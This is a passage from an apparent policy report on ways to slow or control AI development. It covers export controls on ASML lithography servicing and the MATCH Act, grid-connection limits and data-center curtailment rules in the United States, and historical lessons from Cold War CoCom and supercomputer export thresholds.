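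The threat behind the 150-day deadline is weaker than it looks. As a last resort, Washington could cut ASML off from the American technology in its machines, but Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants also depend on ASML, and no other company could replace it. Fines are a more plausible punishment. Dutch cooperation would still make the controls work better, because Dutch officials can inspect ASML's shipments and service records directly.

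### Acting under existing rules

Chiu argues in Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, that the Commerce Department could respond to the servicing problem under existing American export rules. It could, for example, end the exemption that Dutch and Japanese firms have from the December 2024 equipment rule. It could do this without Congress, start with particular factories or parts, and reverse course if the measure backfired. That flexibility is valuable because so little is known about the effects of ending service.

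The Netherlands would object to this too, since the rule would reach just as far. An administration with the power may also not want to use it, and the long pause since December 2024 is a large part of why Congress is trying to legislate. Chinese companies could also wait for the next president to relax a regulation, but they would have less hope of that with a statute.

### The bill in December 2026

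The Senate attached the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, the same route that failed for the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. The House and Senate versions may differ on the most disputed point, the cut-off of servicing. ChinaTalk found the two versions identical in substance, but in late November LithoWar described the cut-off as a feature of the Senate version.

Support for the MATCH Act grew in the autumn during a controversy over Nvidia and the possible smuggling of AI chips to China. In early December Senator Banks urged the Senate to pass the export-control provisions in the defense bill without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the act was too broad and needed changes first. If Congress cannot agree on those changes before it finishes the defense bill, the act may have to wait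 until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December to try to stop the act. Until Congress or the Commerce Department acts, ASML can keep servicing the machines in China and selling the NXT:1980Di to the factories that Dutch rules still allow.

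## Can limited electricity serve as a brake on AI?

Electricity is in short supply, but no single supplier controls it. A government that wants to use electricity to slow AI therefore has to rely on slow grid construction or on its legal power over who may connect to the grid. Slow construction delays data centers only until the grid catches up. Legal power can last, but American officials have so far used it mainly to protect the grid and limit other customers' bills.

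### Why power is a different kind of limit

A large data center needs transmission lines, substations and generators, which take years to build. It also needs a grid operator's permission to connect, because the operator has to check that the new load will not cause blackouts. Both limits are local, so an official who refuses a connection in Virginia stops a data center there but has no effect on one in China. Lithography controls, by contrast, restrain a rival without restricting domestic companies.

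Large gas turbines come closest to exclusive supply in this market, since they come mostly from GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Developers can substitute smaller engines, or solar panels with batteries. But Akimitsu points out that solar cells, wind turbines and grid batteries all depend on refined minerals, and that processing of graphite for batteries, which China dominates, scores 8,649 on the concentration index. So the rival controls the main exclusive supply behind renewable power.

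### From a request to a running data center

A developer first secures a site and asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers then model whether the existing lines can carry the load, and what happens to the grid if the whole site suddenly switches off. According to the *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, the central United States grid operator Southwest Power Pool (SPP) may require up to three extra studies of a large site.

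The studies often find that the utility has to build something. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of load growth in Dominion's part of Virginia had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment, or about $1.2 million per megawatt.

Then the electrical equipment has to arrive. In 2025 American buyers typically waited more than two years for a large transformer, and turbine makers were quoting delivery dates near the end of the decade. Once the substation is ready, the utility switches the site on in stages as the servers come in.

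A connection does not guarantee enough electricity to send through it. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois, holds auctions to secure generating capacity in advance. The auction for 2027/28 secured 6.6 gigawatts less than PJM needs for reliable service, according to FERC (2026).

### Two separate queues

New power plants and new data centers wait in different queues. Power plants in the United States typically wait the five years mentioned earlier, and missing a round of studies can add a lot to that. Oklo, a nuclear developer, said its 750-megawatt project in Virginia would lose at least 18 months if it missed PJM's current cycle, but FERC refused to reinstate the project (Howland, *FERC rejects Oklo complaint seeking to reinstate project*, 2026). PJM now has a faster track, but it takes at most ten large requests a year (Troutman Energy Report,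 *FERC Approves PJM's Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track*, 2026).

How long a new data center waits for power depends heavily on the utility. In 2024 Dominion warned that the largest sites in Virginia could wait up to seven years. The grid operator SPP offers temporary service for up to seven years to sites whose permanent grid upgrades are unfinished.

The size of a grid connection queue is a poor guide to how long it will take to clear. In Texas, requests to connect large loads totaled 438 gigawatts in June 2026, almost 90 percent of that for data centers (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). By early August the total was 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the Texas grid's record demand of about 85 gigawatts, set in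 2023. Developers often file requests in several places for a data center they intend to build once, so most of this load will probably never appear.

PJM's forecasts have also been unreliable. PJM had planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts, but after utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads, analysts at Jefferies thought it could shrink to 630 megawatts (Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The drop reflects unreliable forecasts more than new supply, but a policy that counts on years of scarcity could still lose part of that scarcity when forecasts are revised.

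### The federal proceeding on large loads

In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts, under section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets the secretary propose rules to the commission. FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000* lists the ideas up for comment. One would let sites that agree to cut their use in emergencies move through connection studies faster, perhaps within 60 days. Another would make large loads pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause.

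On 18 June 2026, FERC issued separate orders to six regional grid operators instead of writing a national rule. It acted under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which covers rates and terms that are unjust or discriminatory. Each operator had to defend its existing rules or explain how it would change them. Steptoe's *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads* notes that this approach avoided a dispute over whether FERC has authority over every direct connection of a large load. The order to PJM suggests a threshold of 50 megawatts at a single site, connected at more than 69 kilovolts.

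Grid operators filed proposals with FERC on 16 November for connecting large loads. PJM wants to study new loads and generators together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible loads, sites that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If these reforms work, limited electricity will be a weaker brake on AI, because the reforms are meant to connect data centers sooner.

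FERC has also limited what a grid operator may do on its own. PJM had proposed to let new data centers connect without bringing new power supply if they agreed to be cut off first when power ran short. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). That leaves the authority to cut off data centers largely with the states.

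### Texas: a curtailment law and a pause

Texas already had such a law. *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, sets standards for new connections above 75 megawatts, a threshold that state regulators may lower. Developers must pay at least $100,000 for the first study, prove that they control the site, and disclose whether they have a similar request pending elsewhere in Texas, though not in other states.

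The curtailment power applies during "firm load shed", when the grid operator orders utilities to cut customers off in an emergency. Before a new customer connects at transmission voltage, its utility must have a procedure, and any necessary equipment, for cutting that customer's load. This applies to sites connected after 2025, except certain critical industrial and gas facilities. Under a separate provision, the operator can have a site run its backup generators or reduce its load if those generators can meet at least half the site's demand, but only after the operator has used nearly all its other tools. The law also creates a voluntary scheme that pays large sites to cut demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

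Emergency power cuts would not slow AI much. In the winter storm of February 2021, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, cut customers off for about three days. That is 0.8 percent of a year, and a data center with enough backup generators could keep running throughout.

In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott took a much stronger measure, ordering a stop to new data center connections until ERCOT and state regulators had audited every request in the queue. Projects that fail to disclose their owners, finances and water use could lose access to the grid (Patel (2026), in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). The research firm BNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of load (Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December.

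However, in September, during the pause, regulators adopted softer connection rules for data centers than they had proposed in March, so the state was not turning against data centers in general. The regulators dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power, DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*.

### Local pauses, and proposals aimed at AI itself

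Local governments can also limit data centers because they decide how land may be used. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new data center applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Loudoun matters because northern Virginia has one of the densest clusters of data centers in the world. But a pause on applications leaves existing sites running, and developers can apply in a neighboring county.

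Few proposals use these powers to slow AI itself. The best known came from Senator Bernie Sanders, who called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building data centers, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with the technology. A national ban would keep developers from moving projects to another county or state, but not from moving them abroad.

| Lever | Legal basis | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
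|---|---|---|---|
| Federal connection rules | Federal Power Act, section 206 | 50 MW or more, above 69 kV (suggested) | Operators filed proposals on 16 November |
| Texas connection standards | Senate Bill 6 | Above 75 MW | Regulators adopted rules in September |
| Texas curtailment | Senate Bill 6 | New customers at transmission voltage, with exceptions | In force |
| Texas pause | Governor's order to regulators and ERCOT | All data center requests in the queue | Audit due in December |
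| Loudoun County pause | Local control of land use | New applications | Board voted for it in September |
| National moratorium | Would need an act of Congress | New data centers | Proposal |

### Lawful ways around the limit

The most direct way to avoid the queue is to generate power on site. In July 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, granted xAI an air permit for 15 gas turbines, totaling 247 megawatts, at its Memphis data center. By the earlier figure for Nvidia's H100, the turbines could run almost 200,000 chips, though cooling would take some of the power. Generating on site avoids the wait for a new transmission line, but developers who want large turbines have to wait for manufacturers to supply them.

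A site can also connect beside an existing power plant. In July 2026, Texas approved an AI data center next to a wind farm on the condition that it cut its demand quickly in grid emergencies (Wilden 2026, *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*). Senate Bill 6 gives ERCOT 120 days to study many such arrangements and regulators another 60 days to decide. If the regulators miss their deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

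Making demand flexible is often cheaper than building new supply. The grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, so a data center that can pause for a few dozen hours may fit on lines that are otherwise full. Under SPP's temporary service, a site draws power when the lines have room and accepts interruption when they don't. FERC wants the other grid operators to consider similar services. AI training suits interruptible service fairly well because developers can save a run and resume it later, whereas chatbot users expect an immediate answer.

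Large buyers can also pay for new supply. Google and Constellation, which owns nuclear plants, agreed on a deal in early October 2026. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) puts the deal at 890 megawatts of new nuclear supply. That is about 13 percent of the shortfall in PJM's auction.

The remaining option is to build abroad. CNAS argues that American AI companies need data centers in allied countries to get enough capacity, and a strict limit at home would push more of them there. Moving takes time, and it may put the chips under another government's authority.

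### A limit on one country

China would have little trouble powering more AI. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, according to the two governments' statistics. It also added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, compared with about 50 in the United States. Much of the new Chinese capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum output, but the difference is still very large after accounting for that.

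China has enough electricity for its AI chips but too few chips. Suppose American companies can get 10 million AI chips a year and have power for 7 million, while Chinese companies can get 1 million and have power for 20 million. The United States then runs 7 million new chips and China runs 1 million. If Washington limits the power for American data centers so that they can run only 5 million, the United States runs 2 million fewer chips and China still runs 1 million. Building more power stations in China wouldn't increase that number.

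But American companies would have 5 million chips they could not run at home. Chipmakers would want to sell them abroad, and the argument that each export deprives an American buyer would no longer apply. If China were allowed to buy just 1 million, its total would double, and it already has the electricity to run them. A country that restrains its AI only by limiting electricity therefore depends more than before on its chip controls, or on persuading its rival to accept a similar limit.

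### What lasts after the shortage

The effect of a queue is easy to overstate. If the power available to AI grows by a factor g each year, and a rule delays every new site by d years, the share lost at any moment is

Share lost = 1 − g^(−d)

If the industry's power supply grows by 50 percent a year, a one-year delay leaves the industry with a third less power than it would otherwise have had. A four-month delay, about the length of the Texas audit, would reduce power by 13 percent if it applied everywhere, or by about 3 percent if it affected only a quarter of planned capacity. The delay doesn't change the growth rate, and the industry can make up the loss once the rule ends if it has the chips and equipment ready. When chips limit growth more than power does, as they did for most developers in 2026, the delay may have no effect.

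A legal ceiling on total power would have a much larger effect. Suppose that AI computing would otherwise triple every year and that chips do 40 percent more computing per watt each year. If power were fixed and operators replaced old chips promptly, computing would grow about 5-fold in five years instead of 243-fold. Like the ceiling on packaged chips described earlier, a power ceiling would remain effective as capacity grew. No American government has set one, and it would give companies a strong reason to build abroad.

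Permit requirements also remain after the shortage ends. Loudoun County can still refuse an application when electricity is plentiful, and an air-quality agency can still reject a set of turbines. But these refusals may be harder to justify legally. Texas could justify its pause by pointing to an unmanageable queue, whereas a regulator responsible for a reliable power supply has a weaker case against a data center when there is power to spare.

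The equipment for curtailment will outlast the shortage too. SPP's rules require large sites to give the transmission operator a way to disconnect them remotely, and the Texas law requires a procedure for cutting the load before the site connects. But there is no authority to use these measures for anything other than grid reliability. A legislature could grant it, but a site with its own generators might keep running after the grid cut it off.

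### Finding data centers by their power use

Electricity records can show a government where the large sites are. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, FERC's suggested threshold of 50 megawatts corresponds to about 40,000 chips, and the Texas threshold of 75 megawatts to about 60,000. The true numbers are somewhat lower because cooling also uses power.

Some of the new rules give grid operators much more information than a monthly bill would. SPP requires large sites to send load data in real time and forecast their demand, and limits how fast that demand may rise or fall. According to Howland (2026), in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, the Energy Department told FERC in October 2026 that continuously tracking whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or cancelled would help assign costs to the right customers. An AI regulator could use the same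 records to see which sites were about to open if the law allowed the agencies to share them, but Texas treats much of this information as confidential.

Power data can't show what a site is for. A 60-megawatt load might come from an AI cluster, a bitcoin mine or ordinary cloud servers, and even a confirmed AI cluster might be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Telling these apart would take inspections or monitoring of the chips.

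Developers could also stay below the threshold. FERC's definition counts all the connections at one site together, so splitting a site's supply among several connections would not help, but five separate sites of 45 megawatts would each escape it. A site with no grid connection would not appear in these records, although its gas pipeline and air permits would still be on record elsewhere. As chips do more computing per watt, a fixed megawatt threshold also misses more computing. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, a site just below 50 megawatts could do about five times as much computing after five years, so a regulator that relies on power data would have to lower the threshold regularly.

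## What became of Cold War controls on computers and machine tools?

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies ran a system of export controls against the Soviet bloc that covered machine tools and much else. American controls on computers grew out of that system. In the 1990s, the United States had to keep raising the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, because ordinary machines kept reaching it. A power threshold for data centers does not have to keep rising in this way. The computer controls lost force even though American firms still dominated the market and no foreign supplier had caught up.

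### How CoCom worked

The system centered on the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. Its members, 17 by 1989, were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) explain in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that CoCom remained an informal "gentlemen's agreement", with no treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

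Mastanduno says in the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* that delegates met in Paris every week to negotiate lists of items with both civilian and military uses, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. In the early years the lists even included typewriters, according to Galeev and Sastry's ChinaTalk essay, *The Cold War History of Export Controls*.

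A CoCom member that wanted to sell a listed item could request an exception by showing that the item no longer mattered militarily or was unlikely to have a military use. The other members could block the sale. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996, leaves each decision to the seller's own government.

Exceptions to the controls soon rose to thousands a year as relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s. The United States asked for many of them. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American firm, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped them build more accurate missiles. As the United States requested more exceptions, its partners did too.

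Some CoCom members ignored the rules, often for commercial reasons. Trade with the Warsaw Pact made up at most 10 percent of members' trade, but the Soviet Union was a major customer for certain firms. If a company refused an order, a competitor in another member country could take it. Several European governments also believed trade would improve relations. When the United States enforced the rules more strictly than its partners, American firms lost market share and the Soviet military still got advanced technology. Only the United States controlled re-exports, so a machine could be shipped legally to one country and then sent on to another.

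### Milling machines for Soviet submarines

The best-known breach took place in the early 1980s. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled milling machines that were clearly on CoCom's lists. Galeev and Sastry report that the Norwegian trade ministry recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese trade ministry recorded them as older models that CoCom did not control. The suppliers kept updating the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to make quieter submarine propellers, which American analysts discovered in 1987.

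Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment in violation of CoCom's rules. The French government defended those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom "did not work very well."

Washington punished both suppliers. Galeev and Sastry call this the only case of evasion that drew a strong American response, and they think fear of Japanese competition was part of the reason. The punishment came years after delivery, so it could not stop the buyer from using what it already had. Penalties on sellers likewise cannot stop buyers in China from using the lithography machines they already have.

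### Why the lists kept growing

Lind and Mastanduno conclude from CoCom that lists of controlled goods grow until they are hard to enforce, that a determined target gets much of the technology anyway, and that enforcement turns allies against one another.

The evidence that the lists grew begins with a change in what American officials wanted to control. In 1976 the Bucy Report, written for the Defense Department, argued that the knowledge needed to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product itself. The department then drew up a list of 15 broad areas of critical technology. Officials could often tell a military product from a civilian one, but the same know-how was used to make both. The Bucy Report even favored controlling computers for ordinary commercial use, because they would accustom Soviet society to advanced technology.

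The control lists also grew for political reasons. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979, some of them in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, the United States pressed its partners to restrict personal computers. Presidents Carter and Reagan also used export controls to respond to events such as the trial of a Soviet dissident. CoCom's other members had agreed to withhold military technology but objected to using the lists for general foreign policy.

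CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow, and worse in the 1970s and 1980s. That fits Lind and Mastanduno's explanation, but the arms race also came to depend much more on electronics then, which gave the Soviets more reason to evade the rules. A growing list is also not always a sign of poor discipline. Lind and Mastanduno count the 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of the same pattern, but those controls closed a gap that had let Chinese firms buy memory for AI processors.

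### What the Soviet Union got, and what it could use

The Soviet security service, the KGB, set up a department for acquiring Western technology in 1963. By the early 1980s, about a thousand of its agents were doing this work. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence operations. This figure is weaker evidence against CoCom than it looks, because it leaves out technology the Soviets wanted but failed to get. They may also have relied on spies because the controls made open purchase difficult.

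The Soviet Union often struggled to use Western technology even after obtaining it. Soviet engineers tried to copy Western plants, but Western technology had advanced by the time they finished. Managers had production quotas to meet and little reason to experiment. One group made British exporters of chemical equipment replace the instruction "open valve A" with "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that ministries and state enterprises also bid against one another for the same machines. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be competing for the same IBM computer.

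Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet economy held the country back more than CoCom did. They expect controls to work less well on China, whose companies are much better at absorbing and improving on foreign technology.

### The pipeline dispute

After Poland's communist government declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union. In 1982 it extended them to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, whose country faced layoffs as a result, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." The French foreign minister warned that the policy could be the beginning of the end of the Atlantic alliance.

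European governments told their companies to fulfil the pipeline contracts and threatened to retaliate unless Washington withdrew the measures, which it did within months. The Soviet Union was "virtually unaffected". The United States did not control the chokepoint it had tried to close, because the suppliers were in countries that wanted the pipeline. Its partners also broke no agreement, because theirs covered military technology and the pipeline was an energy project. The Dutch government makes a similar objection to American rules on ASML's DUV machines, though ASML would be much harder to replace than the pipeline's suppliers.

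### Did CoCom succeed?

Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom failed if its purpose was to keep the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, because the Soviets threatened NATO for four decades. If its purpose was to preserve a Western lead in military technology, they think it plausibly helped, though they can't separate its effect from the damage done by central planning.

Estimates of the American lead over the Soviets are hard to reconcile. In 1978 the official who had directed the Defense Department's export controls said they had contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that the lead in microelectronics was 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years a decade later. If the later figures are right, the Soviets narrowed the gap by about six years while CoCom was in force, though its members were granting exceptions freely at the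 time.

Galeev and Sastry write that "for all intents and purposes, it worked", but later in the essay they treat its results as mixed. They do not define success, but they describe the aim as keeping the West technologically ahead, which is close to Lind and Mastanduno's more modest measure. The two accounts therefore disagree less than their main conclusions suggest.

The verdict is more favorable for computers alone. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments, examined whether the Soviet bloc had acquired and used the West's most powerful machines. It found few cases and called the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations". Supercomputers were easy to control because manufacturers built only a few of each model, sold them directly and sent their own staff to install and maintain them.

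Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls at chokepoints work best in the short term, before the target adapts. CoCom's record does not fit this pattern neatly, since its better years came more than a decade after it began. Mastanduno still thinks such controls are worth the effort if governments keep the list of controlled goods short and expect only a modest benefit.

### The rising computer thresholds

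Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries. Personal computers made that impractical, because factories around the world were making millions of them. In January 1985 the Commerce Department freed the first of them for export, including the IBM PC-XT.

Supercomputers remained subject to controls. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their sales, at first using a list of about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), which officials could calculate from the hardware without running any software. Machines above the threshold needed security safeguards, which were lighter for allies.

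In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The third tier, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones until 2000. The table draws on Goodman and colleagues and on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report. Some changes took effect several months after the date shown.

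| Date | Threshold (Mtops) | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Buyers generally, with exceptions for allies |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Buyers generally, with exceptions for allies |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Third tier, civilian (military: 2,000) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Third tier, civilian (military: 6,500) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Third tier, civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Third tier |
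| January 2001 | 85,000 | Third tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Third tier |

Between January 1996 and January 2002, the limit for the third tier rose 27-fold, equivalent to doubling every 15 months, but it didn't change for the first three and a half years.

Scandals made it harder to relax the rules. After the 1996 changes, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute. Congress then required companies to notify the government before selling any computer above 2,000 Mtops to a third-tier country, and required officials to inspect each machine after delivery. The president could raise the notice threshold only after reporting to Congress and waiting six months.

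By January 2002 the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some for computers no longer advanced enough to control. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (1998) that inspections could confirm only where a computer was, not what its owner was doing with it.

### How ordinary processors caught up

Supercomputer makers undermined the distinction themselves. Bringing a new microprocessor to production cost billions of dollars, and only the personal computer and workstation markets were large enough to recover that cost. So by 1995 nearly all makers of large parallel machines used processors designed for workstations. Fast computers were increasingly built from large numbers of ordinary chips, which buyers could get almost anywhere.

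The F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, was designed on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 Mtops. New desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops, a range that included the 7,000 Mtops limit applied to civilian buyers in China eight years earlier. The 2002 threshold of 190,000 Mtops matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium chips.

Buyers could also import a small machine and enlarge it. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold one model for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. Customers could add processors to machines of this kind without the manufacturer's help, and the manufacturer might never know. The Stanford group's 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, proposed that officials rate each machine at the highest performance it could reach, however it was configured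 when it left the factory.

Clustering, or linking separate computers to work on one problem, was even harder to prevent. It required only workstations, standard network equipment and software that anyone could download for free. But the networks carried 10 to 100 times less data than the connections inside a supercomputer, and delays were longer by a similar factor. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as analyzing many images, and poorly on weather forecasting, where each piece constantly needs results from the others. In most of the tests that Goodman and colleagues cite, adding machines beyond about a dozen helped little. Clustering therefore made some military uses feasible well before others.

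### A test for whether a threshold can work

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to tell whether any threshold is worth having. It has to lie above the performance that the target can get regardless of the rules, and below the performance that the feared uses require. If A is the fastest machine that governments can't keep from spreading, F the fastest that the target countries already have, and R the lowest requirement among the feared uses still out of reach, a threshold T is viable when

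max(A, F) ≤ T < R

A threshold below this range makes officials try to control computers that buyers can get anyway. A threshold above it removes controls from computers needed for at least one dangerous use. If no dangerous use requires a more powerful computer than the target can already get, no threshold is viable.

To estimate A, the researchers looked at a machine's size, price, ease of upgrading, number of units sold and sales channels. A company can keep track of a dozen supercomputers, but not tens of thousands of workstations sold through dealers. They assumed that a popular model escapes control about two years after its release, once a second-hand market has formed. To estimate R, they asked American military engineers what was the slowest computer they could do their work on. One group of uses, including processing radar images and developing sonar, started at about 7,000 Mtops.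 Another, including military weather forecasting and simulating nuclear explosions with data from past tests, started at about 10,000.

The next table applies the test to these figures and compares the results with the thresholds actually in force.

| Mtops | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available despite controls | 4,200 | 4,800 | 7,600 |
| Start of next group of feared uses | 7,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
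| Viable range | 4,200–7,000 | 4,800–7,000 | 7,600–10,000 |
| Actual limit, civilian buyers | 1,500 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Actual limit, military buyers | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The 1995 limit was far too low. The 1996 civilian limit was at the top of the viable range, but by the study's forecast it was out of date within about a year. The government left it in place until 1999. The military limit never reached the viable range, and officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen it.

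The study projected that freely available machines would pass 16,000 Mtops before 2000, which would put both groups of uses beyond control. More demanding uses could still be controlled, such as processing the signals from a new type of towed sonar, which needed at least 120,000 Mtops. A government can therefore nearly always find a threshold that passes the test, but the control covers fewer and fewer uses. Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and favored indexing them.

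GAO criticized the study for offering no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. GAO also asked government agencies whether any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, and they had no evidence of it. The researchers estimated that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between about 200 and several thousand units. The forecast for A could therefore be off by a year or more, which matters because the viable range moves quickly.

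The study also measured what American engineers needed rather than what foreign weapons programs could do. In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear devices, might now make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 Mtops. Those machines were already too common to control, so under the test officials would stop trying to control them, even though they could still help a weapons program.

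By 2001 GAO and two expert panels wanted to abandon Mtops as a basis for controls. President Clinton favored ending controls on high-performance computers altogether, but the law Congress had passed after the scandals prevented this. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing that law. The Wassenaar countries adopted a new measure of speed in December 2005, and current rules on AI chips still use performance thresholds.

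### Foreign availability

American law has a procedure for ending a control that no longer works. An item has foreign availability if the target countries can get it without restriction from non-American sources, at comparable quality and in sufficient quantity to make the control ineffective. An exporter or a technical advisory committee can submit evidence of this to the Commerce Department. If the department agrees, it can lift the control or approve a licence it had denied.

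Congress strengthened the foreign availability procedure in 1985 to shorten the control lists, but two years later the lists were no shorter, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987). In June 1985, for example, the Commerce Department made a preliminary finding that a type of saw was available abroad. It freed sales to Western countries 13 months later, but sales to communist countries were still restricted in March 1987.

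GAO's full review, also titled *Export Controls*, found that cases took an average of 16 months, although Congress had envisioned 90 days. Some had been open for up to 47 months. Evidence about foreign products was hard to get, and the Commerce Department was reluctant to publish a decision without the Defense Department's agreement. These delays were much too long for products that were quickly replaced. By the mid-1990s a powerful workstation typically had a successor within two years, so an average case would have lasted for most of the workstation's time as the current model.

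The procedure would not have freed high-performance computers from controls. In 1998 GAO found only a handful of foreign manufacturers, mainly in Japan, and their governments had similar controls. China's own machines reached about 2,500 Mtops and India's about 2,000. GAO concluded that third-tier countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign sources without restrictions. Goodman and colleagues had put the level below which controls could not work at more than twice that, because they also counted American machines that would leak through dealers and the second-hand market. The Commerce Department dismissed foreign availability as an outdated Cold War concept, but GAO defended the concept.

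The two findings are compatible, and together they show a weakness in controls that rely on exclusive supply. American firms had few competitors, but they sold too many small, upgradable computers to keep track of them. ASML has a similar hold on its market, but its machines are few and need regular service. AI chips are more like workstations because they are small, easy to resell and made in the millions.

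The procedure still exists. BIS's *Foreign Availability Assessments* invites exporters to apply, and BIS mentions an assessment in 2014 and 2015 that involved China.

### What satellite and encryption controls cost sellers

In 1996 the government moved many encryption products from its list of munitions to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, but *Part 768* of the Export Administration Regulations exempts them from any mandatory review of foreign availability. An American software company therefore could not use that procedure to challenge a control, even if a foreign competitor was selling an equivalent product. In satellites, Lind and Mastanduno report that American firms' share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, and they blame restrictions that led foreign manufacturers to design American parts out of their products. The controls may not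 explain the whole loss, since new competitors might have gained ground anyway. A 1987 National Academy of Sciences estimate, cited in *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, put the cost of all export controls to American exporters at $9.3 billion a year.

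## What became of control over uranium and rare earths?

Foreign supply weakened control over uranium, whereas American computer controls lost force even though few foreign firms could compete. The United States and Britain tried to corner uranium ore in 1944, but within a few years the Soviet Union had found enough of its own. The United States also had a near-monopoly on selling enriched reactor fuel until the 1970s, when the Soviet Union and two European groups entered the market. Control then came to depend on inspections and common rules among suppliers, which have lasted much longer than either monopoly despite serious failures. China's leverage over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, faded after 2010 but had returned by 2025.

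### Buying up the world's ore

The two governments set up the Combined Development Trust to secure uranium for their own bombs and keep it from everyone else, above all the Soviet Union. The Trust also bought thorium, which can be turned into another bomb material. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb program, chaired the Trust. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) reports that his staff first searched tens of thousands of documents for ore deposits in more than fifty countries. To avoid congressional oversight, the bomb program moved tens of millions of dollars for this work through Groves's personal bank account.

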